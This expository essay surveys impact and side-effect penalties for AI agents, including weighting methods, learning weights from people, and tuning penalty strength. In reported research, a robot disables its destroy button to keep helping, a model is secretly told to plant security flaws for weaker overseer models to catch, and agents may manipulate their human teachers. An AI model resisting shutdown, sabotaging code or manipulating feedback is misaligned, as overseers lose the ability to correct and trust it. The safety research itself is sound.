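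The economist David Kreps published a theorem in 1979 that combines likelihood and importance in the same way. It concerns people who choose a menu today and an item from it later, such as someone who books a restaurant without knowing whether they will want fish or steak. Kreps assumed that a longer menu is never worse. He also assumed that if adding certain items to a menu makes no difference, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first one makes no difference either. He proved that anyone who ranks all menus consistently and meets these conditions acts as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued menu A at

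Σ_t max over x in A of u_t(x)

where u_t(x) is the value of item x under taste t.

Counting options, as Pattanaik and Xu did, is the special case of Kreps's formula with one taste for each option and equal values for all options. The formula also accounts for duplicates. A second printing of a cookbook is no better than the first under any taste, so it doesn't raise any maximum or add to the total.

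The formula has no separate term for probability. Making a taste twice as likely and half as strong leaves the ranking of menus unchanged, so a designer can infer only the product of probability and strength from people's choices between menus. That product is what the weights require. The designer can also get it directly by asking people which options they would want to keep, whereas a record of past requests gives only the probabilities.

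### From states to goals, and a preference for simple ones

Attainable utility extends this weighted sum to goals that allow partial success. Suppose the tasks that need an intact vase are all flower arrangements, and the best arrangement scores 1 in the vase and 0.8 in a jug. The penalty for breaking the vase is then 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 instead of 0.7, because the robot can still do most of what people would ask for. A list of states can't represent this unless the designer decides in advance whether a jug is good enough.

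The designer still has to choose the goals and their weights. Turner's first version of attainable utility, in 2018, included every goal that a computer program could express. There are infinitely many such goals, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Turner gave each goal u a weight of 2^−ℓ(u), where ℓ(u) is the length of its description in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a goal with a 20-bit description has about a thousandth of the weight of one with a 10-bit description.

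This is a simplicity prior, so it gives more weight to goals that are short to describe, whether or not anyone has them. Keeping the water from a particular man's last bath gets much less weight than keeping one sensor reading high, because its description has to identify the man, the day and the bucket. If that takes 100 more bits, the weight is smaller by a factor of 2^100. The prior doesn't help much with the gas valve either. "Fill the room with gas" and "keep gas out of the room" have descriptions of nearly the same length, so the penalty for making either goal unreachable is about the same.

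Turner acknowledged that the prior would put most of its weight on goals unrelated to human concerns, but he suspected this wouldn't matter, because more resources and control help with almost any goal. A penalty over nearly any set of goals would then detect an agent gaining a great deal of power. He even considered using a single goal that the agent satisfies just by staying switched on. This reasoning is plausible for large changes in power, and the gridworld results with random goals give it some support for ordinary side effects. But it gives no reason to think the weights will be right for things that hardly affect the agent's power, such as a vase, a valve or a bucket of bath water.

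### Whose tasks count

All these versions still measure only what the agent can do, not what the gas would stop a person in the room from doing.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed an agent that takes other people's prospects into account. The agent has a probability distribution P(V) over value functions, each of which measures how well someone could do from a given state. These may belong to several people, or represent several guesses about one person. When the agent's task ends in state s′, it receives its own reward multiplied by α₁, plus

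γ α₂ Σ_V P(V) V(s′)

The numbers α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients", and the designer can set a separate one for each person. The future-task reward without a baseline or discounting is the special case in which every V describes the agent's own abilities.

In one test, two agents each had to make a box in a workshop that had only one key. The first agent learned its behaviour and the second followed fixed rules. With α₁ at 1, the outcome depended on α₂:

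| α₂ | First agent's behaviour | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 unit by returning the key and the second gains 90, so the first agent returns it at any weight slightly above 1/90. Going second loses the first agent 8 units and gains the other 8, so the first agent switches to going second at a weight of 1.

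Large weights can have odd results. In another of their examples, one agent hates it when others walk through its garden. The acting agent walks around the garden when that agent's coefficient is 1, but raising the coefficient to 10 makes the acting agent spend 50 units on a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the long way round. The formula rewards improvements as well as penalizing harm, so it encourages interference that a baseline is supposed to prevent. A variant that gives no credit for raising anyone's prospects above their initial level reduces this incentive.

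Alamdari and colleagues also replaced the average with the worst case, so that the agent maximizes the lowest V with nonzero probability. They suggest this for avoiding rare disasters, and it would protect the defibrillator without anyone estimating how much it matters. But it ignores how probable each V is. In the room, breaking the vase makes one of the owner's two kinds of task impossible, so the worst case falls from 1 to 0. Filling the room with gas also lowers it to 0. The robot therefore has no more reason to avoid the gas than to avoid breaking the vase, and no reason to avoid the gas once the vase is broken.

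They do not say how to obtain a realistic distribution over other people's value functions. They also point out that different people's rewards can be on very different scales, which the coefficients would somehow have to correct for.

A more recent proposal avoids estimating what particular people want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by the effective number of goals that the person could achieve:

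W = log₂ Σ_g V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they tried, given their limitations and how others behave. Someone who can reliably choose among k goals has a power of log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favors reliable options over unreliable ones. With ζ = 2, two certain outcomes contribute 2 to the sum, while four outcomes that each have a probability of one half contribute only 1.

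In the room example, suppose the goals are the four combinations of an intact or broken vase with clean or gas-filled air. If the robot follows the owner's instructions, the owner can achieve all four at the start and has 2 bits of power. Breaking the vase leaves two goals, or 1 bit, and so does welding the valve. If the robot fills the room with gas and the owner loses consciousness, the owner can achieve only the outcome that has already happened and has 0 bits of power. Measuring the robot's own reachability gave all three actions a penalty of 0.5 on the same four goals. Measuring the owner's power separates the gas disaster from the remedy of welding the valve, even though all the goals have equal weights.

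This works only because the gas incapacitates the owner. If it merely smelled terrible, the owner could still choose between an intact and a broken vase, and welding the valve would again receive the same penalty as releasing the gas. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) explicitly adopts the axiom that goals must be treated equally, so that a person's power depends only on how achievable the goals are, not on which goals are achievable. This axiom plays the same role as the assumption in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem that all single options are equal, and it has the same weakness when some options are much better than others.

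The method also needs weights for people. The 2025 version sums −2^(−W) over everyone, so each additional bit counts for less. Reducing one person from two options to one lowers the sum by 0.5. Giving unlimited options to someone else who already has at least two raises it by less than 0.5, so that gain can never justify taking away the first person's last choice.

In all five training runs of a small gridworld test, a robot with no information about a person's actual goal learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way. This shows that a robot can be helpful without predicting the next task, but the test had only one person and one obvious obstacle.

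The robot aims to increase people's power as well as avoid reducing it, and this can conflict with what people want. In a simplified model with a pause button and a destroy button, Heitzig and Potham find that the robot will usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently end its help. Being able to destroy the robot gives its owner one more option, but under equal weights that option counts for less than all the options the robot's help provides. An owner who cares more about being able to destroy it than about those other options would have to give that option a larger weight.

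## Learning the weights from people

An owner who wants one option to count for more than another needs a way to tell the robot. Krakovna and colleagues proposed learning the weights w_s from human feedback, an idea that remains untested. They cited a 2017 method by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and a model learns a reward that explains their choices. The details missing from the proposal are fairly easy to fill in, and they show what people would have to judge.

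### Comparing two losses

Suppose a person hears about two losses and says which is worse: never again having an intact vase, or never again having an undamaged painting. The total loss from an act a is

L(a) = Σ_f w_f · ΔR_f(a)

where f runs over features such as "the vase is intact", w_f is the weight of the feature, and ΔR_f(a) is how much the act reduces the reachability of the set of states with that feature. A logistic model turns the difference between two losses into a probability:

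P(a judged worse than b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(L(a) − L(b)))

If the vase has a weight of 2 and the painting a weight of 1, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that people will judge losing the vase worse 73% of the time. With equal weights, it predicts an even split, and with a difference of 3, it predicts 95%. A program fits the weights by searching for the values that make people's actual answers most probable.

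Comparing a single pair of losses reveals only the difference between their weights. Weights of 11 and 10 predict the same 73% as weights of 2 and 1, but they make the vase and the painting almost equally important instead of making the vase twice as important. Asking people about bundles of losses can distinguish the two sets of weights. Suppose a lamp has the same weight as the painting. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, people would split evenly over whether losing the vase was worse than losing both the painting and the lamp, while with 11, 10 and 10, almost nobody would think losing the vase was worse.

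Weighting disasters requires asking people about gambles, because everyone gives the same answer when asked only which outcome is worse. People will say that a room permanently full of gas is worse than a broken vase whether clean air matters 20 times as much as the vase or 2,000 times. But if they are evenly split between losing the vase for certain and a 1% chance of losing clean air, clean air has 100 times the weight of the vase. The formula can use this answer directly, since undiscounted reachability is a probability and ΔR for the gamble is 0.01. However, people often judge small probabilities badly, so the weights of the worst outcomes would also be the least certain.

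The questions have to ask people how much they would mind losing access to a state. An owner may strongly prefer to have the vase on the table rather than in the cupboard, but the robot can move it back in seconds, so she doesn't lose access to anything she values either way.

The model weights features because weights for individual states would be almost impossible to learn. The room's 24 states make 276 pairs, and a million states make about 500 billion. The robot's actions also remove states in groups, such as the 12 removed by breaking the vase. An answer about the vase therefore constrains only the sum of those 12 weights, and any division of that sum fits equally well. A feature weight learned from a few answers applies to every state with the feature, including states nobody has thought about.

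In the room example, suppose the weights learned from people's answers are 1/3 for an intact vase and 2/3 for clean air. Breaking the vase then has a penalty of 0.33, filling the room with gas 0.67, and welding the valve 0. With β just above 6, the robot spares the vase when the short cut is worth 2 and does not release the gas when doing so is worth 4. But the method works only if someone has listed both features. Krakovna and colleagues considered two related methods promising but not yet general for the same reason.

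### Reading values from the starting state

One of those methods infers what people care about from the state of their surroundings, without asking them anything. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually been living in a place before a robot arrives, and have arranged it to suit themselves. If a fragile vase in the middle of a busy room is still whole, someone has probably been walking around it. If a person who didn't care about the vase had a one-in-two chance of breaking it on each crossing, it would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving ten crossings.

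Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, works as follows:

1. It assumes that a person, Alice, acted for T steps before the robot arrived.
2. It gives each state a reward θ·f(s), where f(s) lists features such as the number of broken vases and θ contains the value Alice places on each.
3. It assumes that Alice usually chose the action with the best prospects, but chose almost at random when the alternatives were about equally good.
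4. It calculates how likely such a person would be to leave the world as the robot finds it, adding up the probabilities of all possible pasts.
5. It adjusts θ to make that probability as high as possible, with a prior that discourages large values.

The robot then maximizes the inferred reward plus λ times the reward the designer specified.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in five small worlds, each with a specified reward that left out something Alice cared about. They compared it with an agent that had only the specified reward, one with a penalty for any change in the features, and one with undiscounted relative reachability and an inaction baseline. They tuned each method's trade-off against the specified reward.

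| Method | Vase in the way | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard | Distant vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified reward only | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Penalty on changed features | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Only with a weak penalty | Fails | Succeeds |
| Relative reachability | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Only with a weak penalty | Fails | Succeeds |
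| Inferred reward | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The battery world shows most clearly what uniform weights leave out. A toy train stops for good unless someone puts in a new battery within ten steps, and used batteries can't be replaced. Alice started with two batteries and one is gone, so the algorithm infers that she is willing to spend batteries to keep the train running. Relative reachability penalizes using up a battery because every state with that battery becomes unreachable. In the hard version, where the specified reward doesn't mention the train, an agent with this penalty lets the train stop.

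The distant vase shows the opposite weakness. The vase was nowhere near Alice's route, so its survival was no evidence that she valued it. The algorithm gave it a weight near zero, and the robot walked through it. Relative reachability protected the vase because it does not require evidence that anyone values an object. The failure disappeared when the algorithm was not given Alice's starting point and treated every starting point as equally likely, because some of the possible routes then passed the vase.

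Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to cause interference in changing environments, because it uses the starting state as a baseline. The toy train is some evidence against this. The train moves constantly, and the agent penalized for changing features broke it to keep it in place. The inferred reward put no weight on the train's position, since no preference about its position helped to explain the starting state. Food might be harder, because if Alice could have eaten the sushi earlier and hadn't, the algorithm might infer that she wanted it left on the plate.

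θ is a reward for being in a state, not a weight on being able to reach one. A designer could convert θ into weights by giving the set of states with an intact vase a weight proportional to how much Alice seems to dislike a broken vase. Shah and colleagues compared their method with relative reachability but did not try combining the two.

The conversion would not automatically solve the valve problem. Suppose the owner lived in the room before the robot came and could do everything the robot can. She left the valve openable, so she neither filled the room with gas nor welded the valve shut. Swapping the labels "full of gas" and "welded shut" changes neither the room's rules nor its starting state. If the algorithm has a separate feature for each condition of the valve, it must therefore infer that she dislikes welding as much as gas. It can tell the two apart only if the designer gives it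 a feature such as "clean air", which the welded state shares with the starting state.

### Asking what may change

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh have the robot ask the user what it may change. The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. It doesn't change the uncertain features until the user says it may, so asking too few questions can make it slow but not destructive.

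Users would lose patience if the robot asked about everything, so it first works out which answers could affect its plans. In the paper's example, the robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route crosses a carpet. If the carpet is off limits, the best route moves a box and opens a door. If that box is off limits too, the robot would move another box. The slowest route goes around both boxes and uses the same door. The robot repeatedly forbids features that its best plan would change and plans again, which shows that only the carpet, the two boxes and the door matter. It doesn't need to ask about a third box and another door, because no optimal plan would touch them.

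The robot then chooses which of the remaining questions to ask by minimizing its maximum regret, which is the most it could lose by asking one question when another would have been better. Suppose a route it knows is safe reduces its reward by 10, a route that dirties a rug reduces it by 2, and a route that breaks the vase reduces it by 5. The robot can ask about only the rug or the vase. If it asks about the vase and is refused, it has to take the safe route, though asking about the rug might have allowed the route that loses only 2, so its maximum regret is 8. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is a refusal when the vase route would have been allowed, for a regret of 5, so it asks about the rug.

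Zhang and colleagues tested this in 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets. The robot lost no reward for crossing a carpet and a random amount for crossing bare floor, and it could ask one question about k carpets. Like exhaustive search, their algorithm always found a question with the lowest possible maximum regret, but it was much faster as k grew. A simpler greedy method did nearly as well for small k but fell behind as k increased. The advantage was largest when the robot could ask about 4 out of 10 relevant carpets, and the choice of question hardly mattered when it could ask about nearly all of them.

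The robot started with a safe route in all these trials. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that starts without one and must find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. In one example, both available routes change feature A, and one also changes B while the other changes C. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to A being allowed, and 0.6 each to B and C. Asking first about B or C, which are more likely to be allowed, takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking first about A takes 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes. If the robot finds that no safe route exists, it stops and tells the user.

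Neither version produces weights. A permission acts like a weight of 0, and a prohibition acts like a weight so large that no reward can outweigh it, so the user can't say that the robot should dirty the rug if the alternative is breaking the vase. The regret is also measured in task reward, so the robot asks about whatever would save it the most effort and never asks which damage would be worse. The answers could still help set up a reachability penalty, because the designer can drop features that the user doesn't mind changing and ask for comparisons only among the rest.

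Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a third answer, "revertible", for features that the robot may change as long as it restores them by the end. For example, the robot may open a door if it closes it afterwards. This extension is closer to reachability, because an undiscounted reachability penalty also ignores changes that the robot can undo, though it doesn't require the robot to undo them.

### Grading the damage

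*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a way to learn how bad each side effect is. In the paper's example, a robot has to push a box across a room, and nobody has told it that pushing the box over a rug will dirty the rug. The robot collects feedback on its actions, trains a model to predict the penalty for actions without feedback, and plans again with the predicted penalties. The feedback can be direct penalty signals, approval or disapproval, corrections, or demonstrations. The robot can also gather data on penalties by exploring.

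They keep the task reward and the penalty separate rather than adding them, partly because minutes of delay and the cost of cleaning a rug have different units. The robot puts the task first but may give up a set amount of task reward, called the "slack", to reduce side effects. If the fastest route takes 10 steps and the slack is 5, the robot will take up to 15 steps to avoid the rug. If the detour takes 100 steps, it will push the box over the rug.

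The slack is the same however harmful the side effect is. With a slack of 5 steps, a robot would fill the room with gas if avoiding it took 6 extra steps. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, and this restriction is essential. A weighted penalty avoids this problem because a large enough weight on clean air can justify a detour of any length.

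*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) extends the idea by letting the robot choose how to ask as well as what to ask about. The robot groups similar states and asks most often about groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions, but it samples at least one state from every group. It then chooses a format based on how much it has learned from that format, how much effort the format demands and how likely the person is to respond, with a bonus for formats it has rarely used. It converts the answers into three labels, with penalties of 0 for no side effect, 5 for a mild one (such as breaking a vase on a carpet) and 10 for a severe one (such as breaking a vase on a hard floor). A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, predicts labels for the remaining states from their features. Anand and Saisubramanian report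 that the method used feedback efficiently in four simulated environments.

The feedback format affects what the robot learns. A person who only approves or disapproves can't say how bad an action is, so every disapproved action gets the severe penalty of 10. When the robot asks which of two actions is safer and both are harmless, the person picks one at random and the robot labels the other as severe. The robot can distinguish mild effects from severe ones only if people also state the severity.

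A person labelling severity would easily separate the two ways of silencing the valve, marking opening it as severe and welding it as harmless. But severity labels apply to an action's immediate effects, whereas a reachability weight also covers what the action rules out later. If the robot drops the only key to the medicine cabinet down a drain, nothing looks damaged, and a person watching might not object. A reachability penalty counts the loss immediately if the list includes being able to open the cabinet.

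A designer can turn the labels into weights by asking how severe it would be to lose each feature permanently. If losing the vase is mild and losing clean air is severe, the penalties of 5 and 10 become weights of 1/3 and 2/3, as in the example with comparisons. The ratio comes from the designer's choice of 5 and 10, not from people's answers. With only three labels, nothing can count for more than twice as much as a mild effect. At β just above 6, the robot would still release the gas for 5 units of reward.

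A person can sometimes make small changes to the robot's surroundings, instead of teaching it weights, so that its usual behaviour does less harm. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) propose this in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, noting that feedback often takes a lot of effort to collect and that the speed of learning depends on how the robot represents states. An owner could put the vase on a high shelf, which takes a minute and requires no weights, but this works only for hazards the owner has noticed.

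### Why not learn the whole reward?

If people have to express their values anyway, a designer could use the same effort to learn a complete reward and leave out the penalty. In a 2019 talk (slides on the Future of Life Institute website, 2019), Krakovna raised the open question of whether measuring side effects is useful if an agent can learn to avoid them with people in the loop. A good general argument for learning rewards, noted in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is that feedback is often closer to the true objective than a reward written by hand.

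A separate penalty is worthwhile only if, as Krakovna requires, it needs less information than learning human values in full. On AXRP, she described work on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment" and gave a reason to expect that it needs less, since a general idea of what people don't want may be easier to capture than everything they do want.

The weights in a reachability penalty don't have to be learned as precisely as those in a reward, though there are just as many of them. With the two features "intact vase" and "clean air", each has two numbers to learn. Suppose that the robot should spare the vase when the shortcut is worth 2, break it if that is the only way to put out a fire and the task is worth 10, and never release the gas for 4. At β = 20, any vase weight between 0.1 and 0.5 produces all three behaviours, with the rest of the weight on clean air, so an estimate can be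 wrong by a factor of two and still be good enough.

The weights can also be reused across tasks. Lindner and colleagues divide a complete reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its surroundings in any task. They think designers are more likely to get the second part wrong, because it has to cover everything outside the task, and they describe impact penalties as a rough approximation of it. Weights on the vase and the air belong to this second part, so an owner who has already answered questions about them doesn't have to answer again when she asks for coffee instead of a box.

 

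Matthew Barnett's point that slightly wrong values do less harm in a penalty than in a main goal also applies to learned weights. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past gave carpets a small positive value in the vase world because most of Alice's possible routes crossed them. Used as a reward, that value gives the robot a reason to stand on carpets, whereas used as a weight in a reachability penalty, it only penalizes the robot for making carpets unreachable, which it had no reason to do. The algorithm also inferred from a basket of apples that Alice wanted more, and sent the robot to pick them although nobody had asked it to. Shah and colleagues say it isn't clear that this is desirable. With non-negative weights and an inaction baseline, a mistaken weight can make the robot too cautious or too careless, but in a deterministic world it can't give the robot a new goal.

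The drawback of this protection is that a penalty also can't make the robot do anything helpful that its task omits, such as delivering the battery in the hard version of the train world. Giving something important a weight of zero is equally dangerous in a penalty and in a reward.

The tolerance for error in the room example also supports Armstrong's point about agreement between people with different values. If one owner gives the vase a weight of 0.15 and another gives it 0.45, they still want the same behaviour in all three cases at β = 20. Their weights can differ as long as they fall on the same side of a few thresholds. The point is weaker when one person cares a lot about something that others consider worthless, as with the widow's bucket of water.

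Krakovna also suggests that a separate penalty is easier to interpret, which depends on the features. An owner can read weights such as "vase 0.3, clean air 0.7" and object to them. She could read Alice's inferred reward just as easily, since Shah and colleagues also used named features. If a neural network supplies both the features and the weights, separating the penalty from the task reward helps her find the part to inspect but doesn't make that part readable.

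### Mistakes in the learned weights

The most dangerous mistakes concern things that nobody asked about, such as a smoke alarm, because random questions can miss rare cases, just as random samples of states can. The outcome then depends on the method's default.

| Method | What it produces | Default without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of losses | Weights on access | Whatever weight the designer starts from |
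| Shah and colleagues | Rewards for features of a state | Close to zero |
| Zhang and colleagues | Permissions and prohibitions | The robot may not change the feature |
| Anand and Saisubramanian | Penalties for actions | No penalty, until the model predicts one from similar cases |

A default weight of zero leaves the robot free to work but the smoke alarm unprotected, while a default of prohibition protects the alarm but can stop the robot from working. Comparisons allow a middle option, in which the designer gives every feature the same positive weight at the start and lets people's answers raise or lower the weights. A feature nobody mentions then keeps its starting weight. This method doesn't help with anything missing from the list of features.

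The logistic model doesn't distinguish disagreement between people from indecision. Suppose 50 people would always judge losing the vase worse and 50 would always judge losing the painting worse. Their pooled answers are evenly split, so the model gives the two objects equal weights, as it would if all 100 people had found the choice difficult. Fitting separate weights for each person preserves the disagreement, but the designer must then choose how to combine them. If one of three housemates gives the vase a weight of 0.9 and the others give it 0, the average is 0.3 and the median is 0. At β = 10, using the average protects the vase from a short cut worth 2, but using the median doesn't. Taking the highest weight anyone gives would protect everything that anyone values, but in a large enough group it might forbid almost every action.

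Individual answers can be wrong too. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that any feedback the robot receives is immediate and accurate, and Zhang and colleagues ran their grid experiments without human users, so neither study shows how well the methods work when people answer carelessly. If the robot can't fully observe its surroundings, it may not know which state a complaint refers to. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that how an agent combines such signals affects its sensitivity to side effects. The survey of human feedback also describes a concern that agents may manipulate their teachers into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy, or learn to exploit errors in human judgement. A designer can reduce the risk of manipulation by collecting the answers and setting the weights permanently before the robot starts work, but then the robot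 can't learn from later complaints.

Inference from the starting state can also go wrong, because not everything in a home is there on purpose. A box may have stood in the hall for a year because the owner likes it there or because she never got around to moving it. What the algorithm infers from such facts depends on how long it assumes people have been acting. When Shah and colleagues set this period too short, the algorithm learned little. With too long a period, it still learned what to avoid, since a vase that survives longer is better evidence of care. But it became worse at inferring tasks, because picking only two apples in 100 steps implies that the person doesn't want apples very much.

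The algorithm also misses things people value but did not bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of atmospheric oxygen, which people need but the algorithm would not infer that they want, because they did not put it there. They consider this a minor problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems. In the valve room, clean air could be a similar case if the owner had never been able to open the valve herself.

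A robot can correct some of these errors by asking questions. Shah and colleagues suggest that it could tell Alice where the inferred reward conflicts with her instructions and ask her for more information. An owner could answer a few questions about the box in the hall much faster than she could list everything in the house she wants to keep.

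## Setting the penalty strength and testing the weights

After setting the weights, the designer has to choose the penalty strength, β. No value of β will work unless the weights give a good plan a low enough penalty compared with a bad one.

### A job that no β gets right

Suppose the owner asks the robot to weld the valve. The robot can take a shortcut that breaks the vase and earn 7 units of reward, take a detour that spares the vase and earn 4, or do nothing and earn 0. Each action incurs its penalty once, and there is no discounting.

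With uniform weights on all 24 states, breaking the vase on the short cut has a penalty of 1/2. Welding the valve then removes 8 of the 12 states that are left, which adds 1/3. On the detour the robot only welds, but with the vase intact this removes 16 states, for a penalty of 2/3. The plans are therefore worth:

- Short cut: 7 − 5β/6
- Detour: 4 − 2β/3
- Nothing: 0

The detour beats the short cut only if β is above 18, and it beats doing nothing only if β is below 6. No β satisfies both conditions, so the robot never takes the detour. It breaks the vase when β is below 8.4 and does nothing when β is above that.

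Dropping the gas-filled states doesn't fix this, but also merging the openable states with the welded ones does:

| Reference list | Short cut | Detour | Robot's choice as β rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state | 0.83β | 0.67β | Breaks the vase up to 8.4, then does nothing |
| Gas states dropped | 0.75β | 0.50β | Breaks the vase up to 9.3, then does nothing |
| Gas dropped, openable and welded merged | 0.50β | 0 | Breaks the vase up to 6, then takes the detour |

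The detour can win at some β only if it earns more reward per unit of penalty than the short cut. Its penalty therefore has to be less than 4/7, or 57%, of the short cut's. With uniform weights it is 80% at every β, so the detour cannot win.

If the designer keeps all 24 states but gives the welded ones more than 60% of the total weight, some values of β make the robot take the detour. At 65%, it does so when β is between about 9.2 and 11.4, and at 80%, when β is between 7.5 and 20.

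A designer could also replace β with a cap on the total penalty. With uniform weights, a cap of 0.7 would allow the detour and forbid the shortcut. But it would also allow the robot to fill the room with gas, since that has the same penalty as welding.

### Starting high and coming down

The host of AXRP asked Krakovna how to set β for a new task that the designer might not be able to simulate. She said the default answer was to start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent starts to act. The hope is that the agent becomes useful before it becomes harmful. She called this ad hoc and warned that a large step could skip the useful range.

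Suppose the welded states have 65% of the weight, and the designer starts with β at 100 and halves it each time. At 12.5 the robot does nothing, and at 6.25 it breaks the vase. The designer has skipped the useful range, between 9.2 and 11.4, where the robot takes the detour. Lowering β by 5% at a time would have found this range, but the designer doesn't know in advance how narrow it is. With gas dropped and the valve states merged, the robot takes the detour at the first setting, because the useful range has no upper end.

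With uniform weights, lowering β in smaller steps doesn't help. The first thing the robot does as β falls is break the vase, so a designer who stops lowering β as soon as the robot acts will choose a value at which it breaks the vase. Someone has to check what the agent did, preferably in a setting where the damage doesn't matter. Krakovna expected designers to tune β in simulations close to the real setting. She recalled that a range of values had worked in the Box world, but she didn't know whether this would hold in more complex environments.

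Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had already described the same procedure and its risk. In their example, a designer spends a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, and the next step skips the safe range and leads to dangerous behaviour. They were more worried that there might be no safe range at all. If every action has effects that the AI can predict, the AI may have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

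Lindner and colleagues explain how this could happen in a chaotic environment. If moving around changes the weather, ordinary actions get a high penalty. Lowering β lets the agent move, but the penalty may not distinguish real damage, such as a hurricane, from the changes that any movement causes. The problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting the consequences of their actions. Making them worse at prediction would be a poor solution, because an agent needs to predict side effects to avoid them.

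Armstrong and Levinstein suggested specifically allowing the effects that people want. Merging the openable and welded states does this for the valve. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, presents a less optimistic view of tuning and concludes that even a correct penalty function may not be a satisfactory constraint.

Increasing β can cause damage if the penalty is faulty. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tests a simple penalty at several strengths in SafeLife worlds. No strength was clearly best, because the penalty almost always reduced the agent's performance on its task. In worlds where yellow patterns appeared at random, the penalty also made the agent more destructive, because destroying new patterns brought the world closer to its initial state. This incentive to destroy comes from the baseline, and a higher β only strengthens it.

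### Adjusting β while the agent works

A fixed β also assumes that one strength suits every situation. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati adjust it after every action instead. Their method doesn't require a list of states. It uses scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models, simple rules or anything else that assigns a number to an action. Each step works as follows:

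1. The agent considers several actions and rates how useful each would be. One of them is a safe default, such as doing nothing.
2. Every overseer scores every action. An action's penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between its scores and the default's.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest usefulness minus β times the penalty.
4. The system observes a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1 (a full violation), and updates β:

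β_new = β + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the violation rate the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a violation raises β by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005. One violation therefore cancels out 19 safe actions, and β stays level when one action in 20 is a violation.

The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. Suppose the default never causes a loss, and that above some strength β_safe the agent never does either. Then β can't rise more than one step beyond β_safe, because it only rises after losses. If β starts at β_0, no higher than one step above β_safe, then after n actions

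average loss ≤ α + ((β_safe − β_0)/η + 1)/n

This bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses, but its second term can be large at first. With α and η as before, β_0 = 0 and β_safe = 1, the bound is 16% after 100 actions and 5.1% after 10,000.

The main theorem requires every action except the default to have a positive penalty. The list with merged valve states breaks this condition, because welding has a penalty of 0. A second result requires only that every harmful action has a penalty of at least some positive number κ. If every action is at most B units more useful than the default, β_safe is at most B/κ. A small κ therefore allows a high β_safe, which means a weaker guarantee early on. If a harmful action has no penalty, the guarantee doesn't hold.

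Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. A language model wrote three fixes for each issue, with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly instructed it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough fix. The fix with the least effort was the default. Ten weaker models each reviewed every fix alongside four random files from the project.

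| Target violation rate | Flawed fixes accepted | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rate stayed close to the target, but at 5% the agent solved only 2.3 percentage points more issues than it would have by always using the default. This may be partly because the formula uses absolute differences, so it also penalizes fixes that the overseers consider better than the default.

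They also tested the method in two text-based adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which players can lie, steal or hurt others to get ahead. In one game, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% produced violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. At the 15% target, the agent earned about as much reward as it did without oversight. In the other game, it earned about a fifth less.

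A third experiment compared adaptive and fixed penalty strengths in a gridworld where the number of animals rose and fell with the seasons. The adaptive agent earned a total reward of 70 and the fixed-strength agent earned 62, at nearly the same violation rate of about 22.5%. In a winter comparison, however, the adaptive agent did more harm (55 units compared with 19) because it relaxed the penalty when animals were scarce. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off. But a step counted as a violation whether it harmed one animal or many, so the controller could not account for severity.

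The designer still has to choose the scoring functions, the loss and the default. Adding more overseers increases the penalty, and the controller compensates by lowering β. In a version with other models, the violation rate stayed within 2.1 percentage points of the target with one to ten overseers. Because the controller adjusts β, the designer doesn't have to get the total size of the penalty right, but the ratio between the penalties for two actions still depends on the scores.

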